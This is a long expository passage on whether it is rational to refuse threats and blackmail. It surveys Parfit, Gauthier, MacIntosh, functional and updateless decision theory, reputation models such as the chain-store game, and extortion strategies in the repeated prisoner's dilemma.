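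Gauthier later dropped the self-interest theory as a premise and argued directly that we would be better off accepting his view. But a useful belief can be false, as he conceded when he imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. In Parfit's version, we would be better off believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie, because the demon rewards that false belief.

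Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, offers a better defence. He thinks an act is rational if it results from a rational way of deliberating, and a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the benefit of things she can do only because others know how she deliberates. He rejects his critics' assumption that each act has its own standard of success, which is whether it makes the agent's life go best from then on, just as each belief has the standard of truth.

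If Gauthier is right, Parfit cannot settle the matter by pointing out that refusing to hand over the coconut is worse for the target than complying. But Gauthier would still have to show that the best way of deliberating leads to refusal, and in this essay he concludes that in cases like hers it normally doesn't.

### Promises and threats in *Assure and Threaten*

Gauthier begins with two farmers who would both gain by harvesting together. The first farmer's crops will be ready a week before his neighbour's. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. If the neighbour foresees this, each will have to harvest alone. The first farmer therefore needs to give a sincere assurance that he will return the help, and he can do so only if he believes it will be rational to keep it.

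Gauthier's test is whether keeping a commitment leaves a person better off than if he had never made it. The farmer's assurance passes because helping in return leaves him better off than harvesting alone, even though he would do best to accept the help and then leave for Florida.

Threats normally fail this test. Suppose two farmers share a lane to the road, and the one who lives farther away plans to stop helping with repairs because he knows the nearer farmer needs the lane and will repair it anyway. The nearer farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane. If he had never made the threat, he would be repairing the lane alone, which he prefers. Carrying out the threat would therefore be irrational, and because he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make it. Gauthier admitted that this conflicted with his earlier defence of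 deterrence.

The farmer who gives an assurance has to act against his interest only after the assurance has worked, whereas someone who makes a threat, or commits to ignoring threats, has to do so only after the threat or commitment has failed. If the threatener on the island makes a single demand and the target keeps her commitment, she ends up at −100. Without the commitment, she would have handed over 4. By Gauthier's test, refusing is irrational for her, so she could not sincerely commit to it.

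Some promises fail the test for the same reason. In another of Gauthier's examples, a man gets 5 if his neighbour doesn't help him. If they help each other, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0. That averages 6.4, so it makes sense for him to promise to return the help. But if he is unlucky he will wish he had never promised, and by Gauthier's test he should then break his word. The neighbour would not accept a promise to help only if all goes well, because he gets 9 by staying out of the deal and would get only 8 on average from such a promise.

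Gauthier's solution is to let people commit themselves to general policies. A firm may retaliate at a loss against a competitor who cuts prices if it is better off overall with a policy of retaliating than without one. The target of a threat could use the same reasoning. Suppose ten people would each demand 4 from her if they expected her to pay, so that without a policy she would lose 40. Her policy of refusing deters nine of them, but the tenth threatens her anyway and does 20 worth of harm when she refuses. Giving in to him would have lost her only 4, but she still loses less than the 40 she would have lost without the policy, so by this reasoning her refusal is rational.

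If the tenth person can do 100 worth of harm, refusing him loses the target more than her policy has saved her. Gauthier says a rational policy can't include "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring disaster on the person who had to carry them out, however unlikely that was. By the same reasoning, the target's policy could not include refusing this man. If she were transparent, he would know this, and so would anyone else who could threaten her with more than 40 worth of harm, so her policy would protect her only from people who could do less harm than that.

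The policy would not free the slave on the island either. We saw that she has to be free for nine periods before she is better off dying as a threat-ignorer than living as a slave. Until then, Gauthier's test implies that she should give in to a new threat. A threatener who understood this would threaten her at once, and she would never reach the ninth period. Gauthier says only that the rational response to a would-be threatener "may be a policy of threat resistance", and that among fully rational people threats might be altogether irrational. He doesn't explain how the policy would still be rational against a threat as terrible as the bomb.

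### Changing what the agent wants

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks that refusing can be rational, but that Gauthier's theories cannot explain why. His *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) takes up an objection Mark Vorobej made to Gauthier's early view. Suppose an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition to have. Before the threat is made, the target does best to be a threat-ignorer, but once she has heard it and has yet to answer, she does best to be someone who gives in. If she applies the theory again then, she should switch to giving in, and a threatener who can foresee this will not be deterred.

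Gauthier replied that the agent had already allowed for the possibility of failure when she chose her disposition, so considering it again would count it twice. MacIntosh rejects this because the agent's situation has changed. The disposition might have deterred the threat when she chose it, but once the threat has been made, it can only harm her.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, calls this the reversion problem. He argues that it arises because the agent's desires stay the same throughout. His solution is that someone who would gain by committing herself to an act she does not now want to perform should come to prefer that act.

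On the island, the target wants to live in freedom, and she is more likely to get this if she would rather die than give in to a threat. MacIntosh's theory implies that she should acquire this preference. If the threatener threatens her anyway, she will most want to refuse. She has no reason to change back, because she now judges that change by her new preferences, which rank giving in as the worst outcome.

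MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person's desires would change by themselves once she saw that the change would serve them, just as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence, so she would not need a hypnotist. He allows that people whose desires don't respond this way might need some technology to change them, but he regards that as a failure of rationality.

MacIntosh's agent now prefers to retaliate, but only against someone whom her commitment made less likely to attack, so she has no reason to retaliate if she learns that her opponent could never have been influenced. A target with a similar preference would give in to a man who threatened everybody out of habit. But the forgetful islander had left her alone until his memory failed, so she would refuse him the coconut and die. MacIntosh's theory therefore supports the refusal that Parfit calls irrational, while keeping the standard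 view that people should do whatever best serves the preferences they have at the time.

He also argues that the theory in *Assure and Threaten* gives conflicting advice. Suppose a leader could prevent a nuclear attack by having himself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. The theory recommends the brainwashing because it would make his life go better. But the theory also forbids the resulting intention to retaliate, because acting on it would leave him worse off than if he had never formed it.

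Lewis had briefly considered implanted desires, and thought that acting on one that didn't fit with the agent's other desires would be rational only in a minimal sense. The target who would rather die than lose a coconut, while she can see her rescuers on the beach, seems to be such a case. MacIntosh would say that her desires don't conflict, because she now wants to live except where that would mean giving in to a threat of the relevant kind.

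MacIntosh's argument answers Lewis better than it answers Parfit, who was asking what would be good for the target. Parfit assumed her interests and preferences coincide in his examples, so he could ignore the difference between them. Once she has changed as MacIntosh recommends, they no longer coincide. She prefers to die, but death may be just as bad for her as before. MacIntosh denies that any fixed standard of a good life could always serve as a rational person's aim, since in these cases the best way to achieve the aim is to replace it with another. This will not persuade someone who thinks a person can want what is terrible for her.

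The threatener can use MacIntosh's reasoning too. If he expected the target to give in, he would have reason to start preferring an explosion to backing down, like the man who went to a hypnotist to become vindictive.

### What both sides accept

The dispute is about what the target should do after a threat is made, and it has little bearing on whether she should become a threat-ignorer beforehand. Parfit stresses that, on both the self-interest theory and Gauthier's theory, people should try to acquire advantageous dispositions. The theories differ only on whether it is rational to act on such a disposition when doing so is bad for the agent. On both theories, then, the target should become a threat-ignorer if she can and the threatener is very likely to notice.

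*Assure and Threaten* complicates this agreement, because it implies that a rational person can't sincerely intend to refuse when refusing would be a catastrophe. But MacIntosh points out that Gauthier's principles allow a government to build a machine that will retaliate automatically, because the machine's later retaliation is not a voluntary act. A target could likewise bind herself with a device that made it impossible for her to comply.

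If the target accepted Gauthier's early view, she might not need a hypnotist, because she could perhaps just decide to refuse. Parfit doubts that this would help her much, since she would first have to make herself believe that a pointless and suicidal act was rational.

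## Decision theories that choose policies instead of acts

Parfit's target needs a hypnotist or a useful false belief to refuse a threat that she expects the threatener to carry out. Some decision theorists think a rational person would refuse without either, and that a threatener who could predict this would not threaten her.

### Three rules for choosing

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums up causal decision theory, the most popular view, with the slogan "Choose the action with the best causal effect." The agent works out what each available action would cause, holding fixed everything she can't affect. A target who has received a threat can't undo that, so she compares only what would happen next if she complied or refused.

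Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, instead treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that turns an agent's beliefs and aims into an action. They argue that the agent should choose the output that would have the best results, assuming that accurate predictions of her decision would change along with it. An accurate prediction has to match her decision, just as two calculators working out the same sum show the same answer, though neither affects the other.

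In one example, an agent and a twin who reasons exactly as she does sit in separate rooms and choose whether to cooperate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist reasons that she can't affect her twin's choice and that defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so both defect and get $1,000 each. A functional decision theorist expects her twin to reach the same conclusion she does, so both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

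Updateless decision theory began with Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai applied his idea to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would have paid on heads. A causal decision theorist who sees heads keeps her $100. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss, being willing to pay was worth an average of $4,950 to her, assuming the predictor makes no mistakes.

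*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes an agent who first finds the policy with the highest expected value among all possible policies, where a policy assigns an action to each thing she might observe. When she observes something, she takes the action that policy assigns to it. The theory is called updateless because she doesn't recalculate which policy is best in light of what she has seen.

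Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory that chooses policies, though they say the difference doesn't matter in any of the cases they discuss.

### Mechanical blackmail

In their blackmail case, the blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She predicts perfectly whether the target would pay after getting the blackmail letter, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the target would pay.

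A causal decision theorist who gets the letter can lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, so she pays. The blackmailer foresees this and blackmails her. Evidential decision theorists, who choose the action they would be most pleased to learn they had taken, also pay, for the same reason, and get blackmailed too.

A functional decision theorist instead compares the possible outputs of her decision function. If the output is to pay, the blackmailer will have predicted it, and she will lose $1,000. If the output is to refuse, the blackmailer will have predicted that too and never sent the letter. She prefers the second outcome, so she would refuse.

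The argument can hold even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay, but has a 0.09 per cent chance of mistaking someone who would refuse for someone who would pay. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 people of each kind.

| | Number blackmailed | Loss to each of them | Average loss over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theorists, who pay | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
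| Functional decision theorists, who refuse | 9 | $1,000,000 | $900 |

Refusing has the lower average cost, so a functional decision theorist refuses even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1 per cent. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011 per cent as a rate at which she would pay. This seems to be a slip for 0.11 per cent, since at 0.011 per cent refusing would cost her only $110 on average.)

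### What the threatener has to be like

More generally, suppose a threatener has probability e of threatening someone who would refuse and probability q of threatening someone who would pay. Refusing a demand D backed by a harm H is better on average if eH is less than qD, or equivalently if e/q is less than D/H. In mechanical blackmail, D/H is 0.1 per cent. For a single demand on the island it is 4 per cent, the same limit that applied when the target was deciding whether to become a threat-ignorer. Parfit would do this calculation only before the threat, whereas a functional decision theorist still acts on it afterwards.

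If the blackmailer sends letters to everybody, e and q are both 1 and a functional decision theorist pays. She would also pay a blackmailer who read her only as well as the Amsterdam observers read photographs, because at their accuracy of about 55 per cent, refusing would cost an average of $450,000 and paying $550. The theory therefore supports refusing a large threat only when the threatener reads people far better than those observers did.

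A policy of refusing to pay can prevent a threat only if the blackmailer's prediction depends on how the target makes decisions. Suppose a blackmailer writes to every doctor because doctors usually pay. He may be right nine times out of ten, but a doctor who refuses would still have received the letter, because he looked only at her profession. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this distinction with an imaginary lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The lesion makes smoking a sign of cancer, but it isn't a prediction of anyone's decision, so a functional decision theorist has no reason to give up smoking.

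This distinction matters for Parfit's fatal coconut, because the forgetful threatener would have made his threat whatever the target was now disposed to do. If she realises this, functional decision theory seems to recommend, as Parfit does, that she hand over the coconut. But she would have to be sure that he had really forgotten, because if she gave in whenever he seemed to have forgotten, he would have a reason to pretend.

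### Schwarz's one-dollar blackmail

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a journal that rejected it, and he later published his criticisms. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin his victim. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The victim is certain that he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't protect him from anyone else.

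Schwarz thinks that the victim should obviously pay. It may be true that if the victim were the kind of person who refuses, the blackmailer would probably have left him alone, but he has already been blackmailed and no choice he makes now can change that. Schwarz admits that this is "not much of an objection", because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer demands $1. Functional decision theory then recommends refusing only if he wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If he wrongly threatens one in two million, two million refusers will lose a total of $1,000,000, all of it borne by one person, while two million people who pay will lose a total of $2,000,000. The refusers do better as a group, but the one he threatens would have lost only $1 by paying.

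Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes by following functional decision theory, and that an engineer designing such an agent would have reason to care about this. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. If we start from when the victim reads the letter, paying is always better.

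Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that their theory seems to do best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour in that problem. This excludes cases where somebody punishes people just for following a particular theory. Schwarz replies that causal decision theorists won't consider these problems fair, because the outcome also depends on things outside the agent's control, such as the fact that the letter has already arrived in the blackmail case.

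In the comments on Schwarz's post, one defender pointed out that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, a person who would refuse can't receive a letter, so the case in which refusing ruins him is impossible. Schwarz replied that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. The defender had already argued that with a fallible blackmailer, such cases would be rare enough that refusers would still do better, which is true on average but doesn't help the person in Schwarz's example.

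Another defender, dxu on LessWrong, argued that the person reading the letter may exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, as part of the prediction. If that imagined person refuses, the real one never gets a letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. dxu's argument is most plausible if the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them in detail, because a prediction based on their faces or past behaviour would not create anyone who could wonder whether he was real.

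Functional decision theory also has a technical gap. An agent who will in fact pay has to work out what would have happened if her decision function had produced a refusal. But a mathematical function can't give a different output from the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 can't equal anything but 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for reasoning about such impossibilities, and Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good model of how to do so. In the blackmail case, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the prediction would change and nothing else relevant would. With a real blackmailer, somebody would have to work out how much his prediction depended on the target's reasoning.

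### Refusal as a commitment

The two sides agree about what the target should do before the blackmailer makes her prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would pay for the chance to bind herself to refuse. The theories could therefore be reconciled by taking causal decision theory to be about which act is best now, and functional and updateless decision theory to be about which commitments are worth making. A target might commit, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to doing. She would then refuse the blackmailer without having to believe that refusing was the best act available or that it could affect an earlier prediction.

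This is close to Parfit's view that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. It also makes Schwarz's example less puzzling, because the victim who refuses to pay $1 is keeping a commitment that was a good bet when he made it. But this doesn't show that he could keep the commitment. If he would abandon it once he faced ruin, a good predictor would know that and blackmail him.

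Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform that act without being bound. Binding oneself takes foresight and sometimes money, and an agent who follows their theory needs neither. They also think the right theory of rational choice should recommend its own use, whereas a causal decision theorist has reason to adopt a different theory before she meets a predictor. Some causal decision theorists accept that their theory has this consequence and don't consider it a flaw.

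The theories also give different advice to someone who first considers committing herself after the blackmailer has made a prediction. Suppose the blackmailer predicts the target's response on Monday and posts the letter, and the target first thinks about blackmail on Tuesday. Binding herself to refuse can't affect Monday's prediction, so causal decision theory gives her no reason to do so against this blackmailer, though it may against later ones. A functional decision theorist would still refuse this blackmailer, provided Monday's prediction was based on an accurate model of how she would reason on Tuesday.

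Schwarz suggests that giving people different desires could also make them refuse blackmail. If the target of mechanical blackmail would get satisfaction worth more than $999,000 from making the blackmailer suffer too, causal decision theory recommends refusing. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given us such desires. Unlike MacIntosh, he doesn't claim that rationality requires anyone to acquire them. He says he would design an agent for a world like ours to follow causal decision theory and care about what happens to others.

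### Which threateners does she expect?

Which policy is best on average depends on what one assumes about the threateners. Suppose that each target of mechanical blackmail will meet one potential blackmailer. Most blackmailers are perfect predictors who threaten only people who would pay, but a share s threaten everybody. A policy of paying costs $1,000 every time, while a policy of refusing costs an average of $1,000,000 × s. Refusing is therefore better if s is below one in a thousand.

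Two updateless agents who get identical letters can both apply the theory correctly and still respond differently, because they started with different beliefs about s. Suppose one started out believing that s was one in 2,000. She expected refusal to cost her $500 on average, so she refuses. The other started out believing that it was one in 500. He expected refusal to cost him $2,000 on average, so he pays.

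The woman who refuses can infer that her blackmailer threatens everybody, because a perfect predictor would never have written to her. Her refusal deters nobody and costs her $999,000 more than paying. But if she had been disposed to pay after reasoning this way, the perfect predictors would have known it and written to her too. Judged from before any letter arrives, refusing is still the better policy.

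If her early belief was wrong, refusing may not have been a good policy. If one blackmailer in a hundred threatens everybody, refusing costs an average of $10,000. She could protect herself with a policy that lets her learn, such as refusing everybody except blackmailers whom the police list as threatening people indiscriminately. In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky insists that updateless agents can learn in this way. They respond to new information as their earlier selves would have wanted, so they don't need to avoid it.

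Soto agrees that agents who choose policies can learn, but says they have to decide in advance which information should affect their actions. Letting actions depend on more information helps an agent respond correctly in some situations but lets others exploit her in different ones. He thinks no rule for how much information to use is right for every agent, whatever her beliefs.

The police list shows why, because if the target pays anyone on it, other blackmailers have a reason to get themselves listed. If s is one in 2,000, as she believes, ignoring the list and refusing everybody costs her an average of $500. Trusting the list costs her less only if fewer than about half of the other blackmailers would get onto it. She has to estimate this share before any letter arrives, and she may be wrong about it too. If she waits for evidence about who gets onto the list, blackmailers may try to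 influence that evidence as well.

Soto mainly considered whether very capable AI systems would bargain well with one another if they were updateless. He has seen no convincing argument that most of them would start with beliefs that let them coordinate, and he suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complicated environments because they would be stuck with bad early beliefs. One of his readers suggested that an agent could update on her own calculations but not on her observations, so that she would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between calculations and observations, and pointed out that other agents might still gain by ignoring that line.

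## Reputation and extortion in repeated dealings

A target who can't change her disposition, and whose decision theory tells her to give in, may still be able to act like a threat-ignorer. If she expects many threats, she can refuse the early ones, even at a loss, so that later threateners expect her to refuse too. She doesn't need a hypnotist to do this, but she has to survive her refusals, and other people have to see them. The island bomb would kill her the first time she refused, so she can build a reputation only against smaller harms.

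### The chain-store paradox

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town, one competitor decides whether to open a shop. The competitors decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor stays out, the store earns 5 in his town and he earns 1. If he enters, the store can share the market with him, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which gives them both nothing.

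The store therefore loses 3 from an entry if it gives way and 5 if it fights. The competitor gains 1 if the store gives way and loses 1 if it fights. A target would face the same numbers if 20 threat-fulfillers came to her in turn, and each time she would lose 3 by giving in or 5 if the threat was carried out.

By backward induction, the target gives in to all twenty threateners. She gives in to the twentieth because that saves her 2 and there is no later threatener to deter. Refusing the nineteenth could not deter the twentieth, so she has no reason to refuse him either, and he knows this. The same reasoning applies back to the first threatener, so she loses 60 in total.

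Suppose instead that she plans to refuse the first 17 and give in to the last three. If the first 17 believe this and leave her alone, she loses only 9. Even if ten of them test her before the other seven are convinced, she loses 59, which is still less than 60.

Selten accepted the backward induction argument as valid game theory, but he did not expect well-informed people to follow it. He suggested that people often decide by routine or by imagining how events might unfold. If he is right, the target can build a reputation, because the threateners don't reason back from what she will do when the twentieth arrives.

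### How a little doubt helps

Fully rational players can also sustain a reputation if the threateners are slightly unsure what kind of target they face. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) added a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs to Selten's game, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a similar model the same year. If the threateners think there is some chance that the target is a real threat-ignorer, an ordinary target has a reason to imitate one.

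The last threatener knows that an ordinary target will give in. He gains 1 if she gives in and loses 1 if she refuses, so he threatens her only if he thinks she is less than 50 per cent likely to be a threat-ignorer.

Suppose that two threateners remain, and that both put this chance at 30 per cent. If an ordinary target always gave in to the first, a refusal would convince the second that she was a threat-ignorer and scare him off. She would then do better to refuse, losing 5 instead of 6. But if she always refused the first, the second would learn nothing from her refusal and would threaten her anyway. She would then lose 8 in total by refusing the first and 6 by giving in.

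In equilibrium, an ordinary target refuses the earlier threatener with probability 3/7. A refusal then raises the chance that she is a threat-ignorer to 50 per cent, and the last threatener leaves her alone with probability 2/3. This makes her expected loss 6 whether she refuses or gives in. The earlier threatener faces a refusal with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so he does better to leave her alone.

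With two threateners left, any chance above 25 per cent would have deterred the earlier one. Each additional threatener halves this threshold.

| Threateners left, including the present one | Chance of a real threat-ignorer needed to deter him |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

If 20 threateners think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the target is a threat-ignorer, the first eleven leave her alone. After that, the threateners begin to test her, and an ordinary target will probably give in before the end.

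While many threateners remain, an ordinary target would refuse just as a threat-ignorer would, so threateners can't tell from a refusal which she is. They leave her alone because they expect her to refuse in either case, so Parfit's objection to displays that are easy to make does not apply here.

This pattern depends on the target gaining more from deterring later threats than she loses by refusing. In Selten's game, refusing leaves the target 2 worse off than giving in, and scaring off the next threatener leaves her 3 better off. In the island example, where refusing loses her 100 and giving in loses her 4, she would have to survive and then scare off more than 24 later threateners to come out ahead.

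If there is no last threatener, backward induction cannot start, and the target can maintain a reputation for refusing even when nobody doubts what kind of player she is. In one equilibrium, she refuses everybody because if she gave in once, all the later threateners would threaten her. But there are many other equilibria, including one in which everybody threatens her and she always gives in.

### Patient targets and patient threateners

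In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result about a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows the history. The result requires the opponents to think there is some chance, however small, that she is committed to the action she would most like to be known for. If she is patient enough, she gets almost as much in every Nash equilibrium as she would by binding herself to that action.

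With the chain-store numbers, a threatener makes his threat only if he thinks the chance of a refusal is at most 50 per cent. A real threat-ignorer is certain to refuse, so by Bayes' rule each refusal at least doubles the probability that the target is one. If that probability starts at one in 1,000, nine refusals raise it above 50 per cent, and nobody threatens her again.

Someone who always refuses therefore suffers at most nine harms of 5, or 45 in total, however many threateners there are. She would lose 3 each time she gave in, so refusing is better if she would otherwise face more than 15 demands. She also has to be patient, because the losses from refusing may all come at the beginning.

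This argument assumes that each threatener cares only about how she will respond to his current threat. Suppose one man will have 20 opportunities to threaten her, and he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she will always refuse and a 10 per cent chance that she will always give in. If he had only one opportunity, he would expect to lose 0.8 by threatening her. With 20, he can try once and stop if she refuses. He then has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 20 and a 90 per cent chance of losing 1, so he expects to gain 1.1.

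A long-lived threatener may therefore threaten her even though he expects her to refuse. Because he expects the refusal, he learns less from it, and the limit of nine refusals no longer holds. He may also persist because he hopes to wear her down or wants to protect his own reputation. The slave on the island faced a long-lived threatener, so she could not have relied on Fudenberg and Levine's result even if his weapon had been less deadly.

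### Making an example of one refuser

A threatener may also have many targets who are watching one another. In the LessWrong post *Blackmail, continued*, Stuart Armstrong thinks it is usually good advice to resist blackmail publicly, but he sees a problem when the blackmailer is threatening a whole group. His example is American prosecutors, who are often said to pile up charges so that defendants will settle for a lesser one. For this to work, prosecutors must occasionally go to trial against a defendant who refuses and win a ridiculously harsh sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that she will refuse makes herself an obvious candidate for that treatment.

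Suppose a threatener demands 4 each from 1,010 people, of whom 1,000 pay and ten refuse. Punishing a refuser costs each of them 100. If letting her off would lead more than 25 of the payers to stop paying, he would lose more than 100, so he does better to punish her. By Parfit's definition, he is then giving her a warning, like the state that punishes one thief to deter others. Punishing all ten costs him 1,000 of the 4,000 he collects, leaving him 3,000.

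Armstrong agrees that if everyone followed updateless decision theory, they would all refuse blackmail and nobody would attempt it. But most people don't follow the theory, and blackmailers can't read minds, so he concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

One of his readers replied that refusers would be safe, however few they were, if they could prove they were refusers, because the threatener could then skip them. Another pointed out that the threatener would also have to convince the payers that he could tell the two groups apart. Otherwise they would see him let refusers off and expect the same treatment. Whether refusing protects a target therefore depends on what the other targets believe, which she may be unable to influence.

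A third reader thought that a typical prosecutor behaves like a short computer script that threatens everybody and seeks the harshest punishment for anyone who won't plead guilty, whatever the defendant signals. Someone else replied that prosecutors do this because it works, but that it works only while most defendants accept plea deals. He had seen estimates that 90 per cent or more of cases end in plea bargains, and said the courts could not handle ten or twenty times as many trials.

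If enough defendants refused together, the prosecutors would have to drop most of the cases, but each defendant is tempted to take a deal while the others hold out. One suggestion was that the group should reward whoever would lose least by refusing. In the example above, 29 more refusers would be enough. The threatener would have to spend 3,900 to punish 39 people and would collect only 3,884 from the remaining 971. The group could promise the 29 volunteers 100 each if he punished them, or 2,900 in all, which is less than the 4,000 it now pays him. If he learned of the promise in time and gave up, the group would owe the volunteers nothing.

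Carrying out a threat can also damage the threatener's reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that it makes future threats more credible and may earn a mafia respect, but suggests that the overall effect on how others see the threatener would be bad in most cases.

### Extortion without a threat

In a long relationship, one person can take an unfair share without announcing anything. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how to do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player always gets more in a single round by defecting, but both do better in the long run if they cooperate.

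Press and Dyson's extortioner looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with a fixed probability. He can choose the probabilities so that, whatever the target does, their average payoffs satisfy

(his payoff − 1) = χ × (her payoff − 1).

The 1 is what each player would get from mutual defection, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, he gains three times as much above that level as she does. He can achieve this by cooperating with probability 11/13 if both cooperated in the last round, 1/2 if only he did, 7/26 if only she did, and 0 if both defected.

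| How often the target cooperates | Extortioner's average payoff | Target's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A target who adjusts her play to earn as much as possible will end up cooperating every time, because cooperating more raises her payoff. The extortioner then cooperates in only seven rounds out of eleven. Press and Dyson simulated a target who faced an extortion factor of 5 and kept making small changes that raised her payoff. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner reached his maximum of 3.94, which left her with 1.59. They also proved that remembering more of the past would not help her.

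The extortioner's opponent gives in because she treats his strategy as fixed. If she realises that he could change it, she can defect and hurt them both in the hope that he will lower his demand. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, the kind of take-it-or-leave-it split that the Tilburg researchers used to study anger. But they say her resistance is futile if the extortioner has set his strategy and "gone to lunch", which is a commitment in Schelling's sense.

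This kind of extortion differs from a threat in Parfit's sense. The extortioner declares nothing, and his target may need many rounds to notice that he is taking more than his share. He punishes her by defecting, which gives him the higher payoff in any single round. If she defects for good, he gets 1 by defecting too and would get 0 by cooperating, so his refusal to cooperate is closer to a warning. He loses by refusing only if she would have cooperated on fair terms, which makes him more like the chair seller who walks away from a sale. By Nozick's definition, he may be making her an offer, because she gets 1.91 by cooperating and only 1 from mutual defection.

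Refusing him is also much safer than refusing the man with the bomb. If they end up defecting in every round, she gets 0.91 less per round than if she had given in, and he gets 2.73 less.

### Holding firm against an extortioner

In Press and Dyson's account, the target adapts to an extortioner whose strategy is fixed. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, studied the reverse case, in which the target's strategy is fixed and the extortioner adapts. They looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner's payoff falls whenever he raises his extortion factor, and called these strategies "unbending". To maximize his payoff against one of them, an extortioner has to lower his factor towards 1, where both players get the same payoff.

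In one example, the target uses a generous version of Press and Dyson's method. She chooses her probabilities so that her payoff always falls short of 3, the reward for mutual cooperation, by twice as much as the extortioner's does. Combining this condition with the extortioner's equation gives him a payoff of (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1).

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff | Unbending target's payoff |
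|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

The extortioner still earns more than his target whenever his factor is above 1, but he would earn even more by being fair. If the target were the one adapting, a factor of 3 would earn him 3.73, so whether he gains from extortion depends on which of them adapts.

If his factor is 3 and he never changes it, she gets 1.40 a round by holding firm and 1.91 by cooperating fully. If he adapts, holding firm eventually gives her 3 a round. Leaving aside the time he takes to adjust, she should hold firm if she thinks there is more than about a 32 per cent chance that he will adapt. That is far lower than the 96 per cent chance of being recognised that she needed when the bomb backed a single demand.

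An unbending target can let some defections go unpunished. One unbending strategy, the PSO Gambler, came from a computer search for successful strategies. It cooperates always after mutual cooperation, about half the time after being exploited, 12 per cent of the time after mutual defection, and never after exploiting the other player.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it did well and switches if it did badly. It is unbending only if taking turns to exploit each other is worse for the players than mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player, mutual defection 0, exploiting the other player 2 and being exploited −3. An extortioner with a factor of 2 then averages −0.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages −0.23. The extortioner still gets twice his opponent's payoff, but since both payoffs are negative, he loses twice as much.

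In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) let the adapting player choose from a wider range of strategies that respond to his opponent's last move. In their version of the game, cooperating costs a player something and benefits the other by a larger amount. If the benefit is at least 1.62 times the cost, his best response to one large class of unbending strategies is always to return cooperation. But if he learns by trial and error in small steps and starts out uncooperative enough, he can end up defecting forever against some of these strategies.

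When both players adapt, the outcome depends partly on how fast each one learns. Chen and Fu found that a target who adapts quickly can still bring about fairness if she stays somewhat unbending. They acknowledge that she may not recognise extortion by a stranger, and that even if she does, she may give up too soon because cooperating gives her a higher payoff in the meantime.

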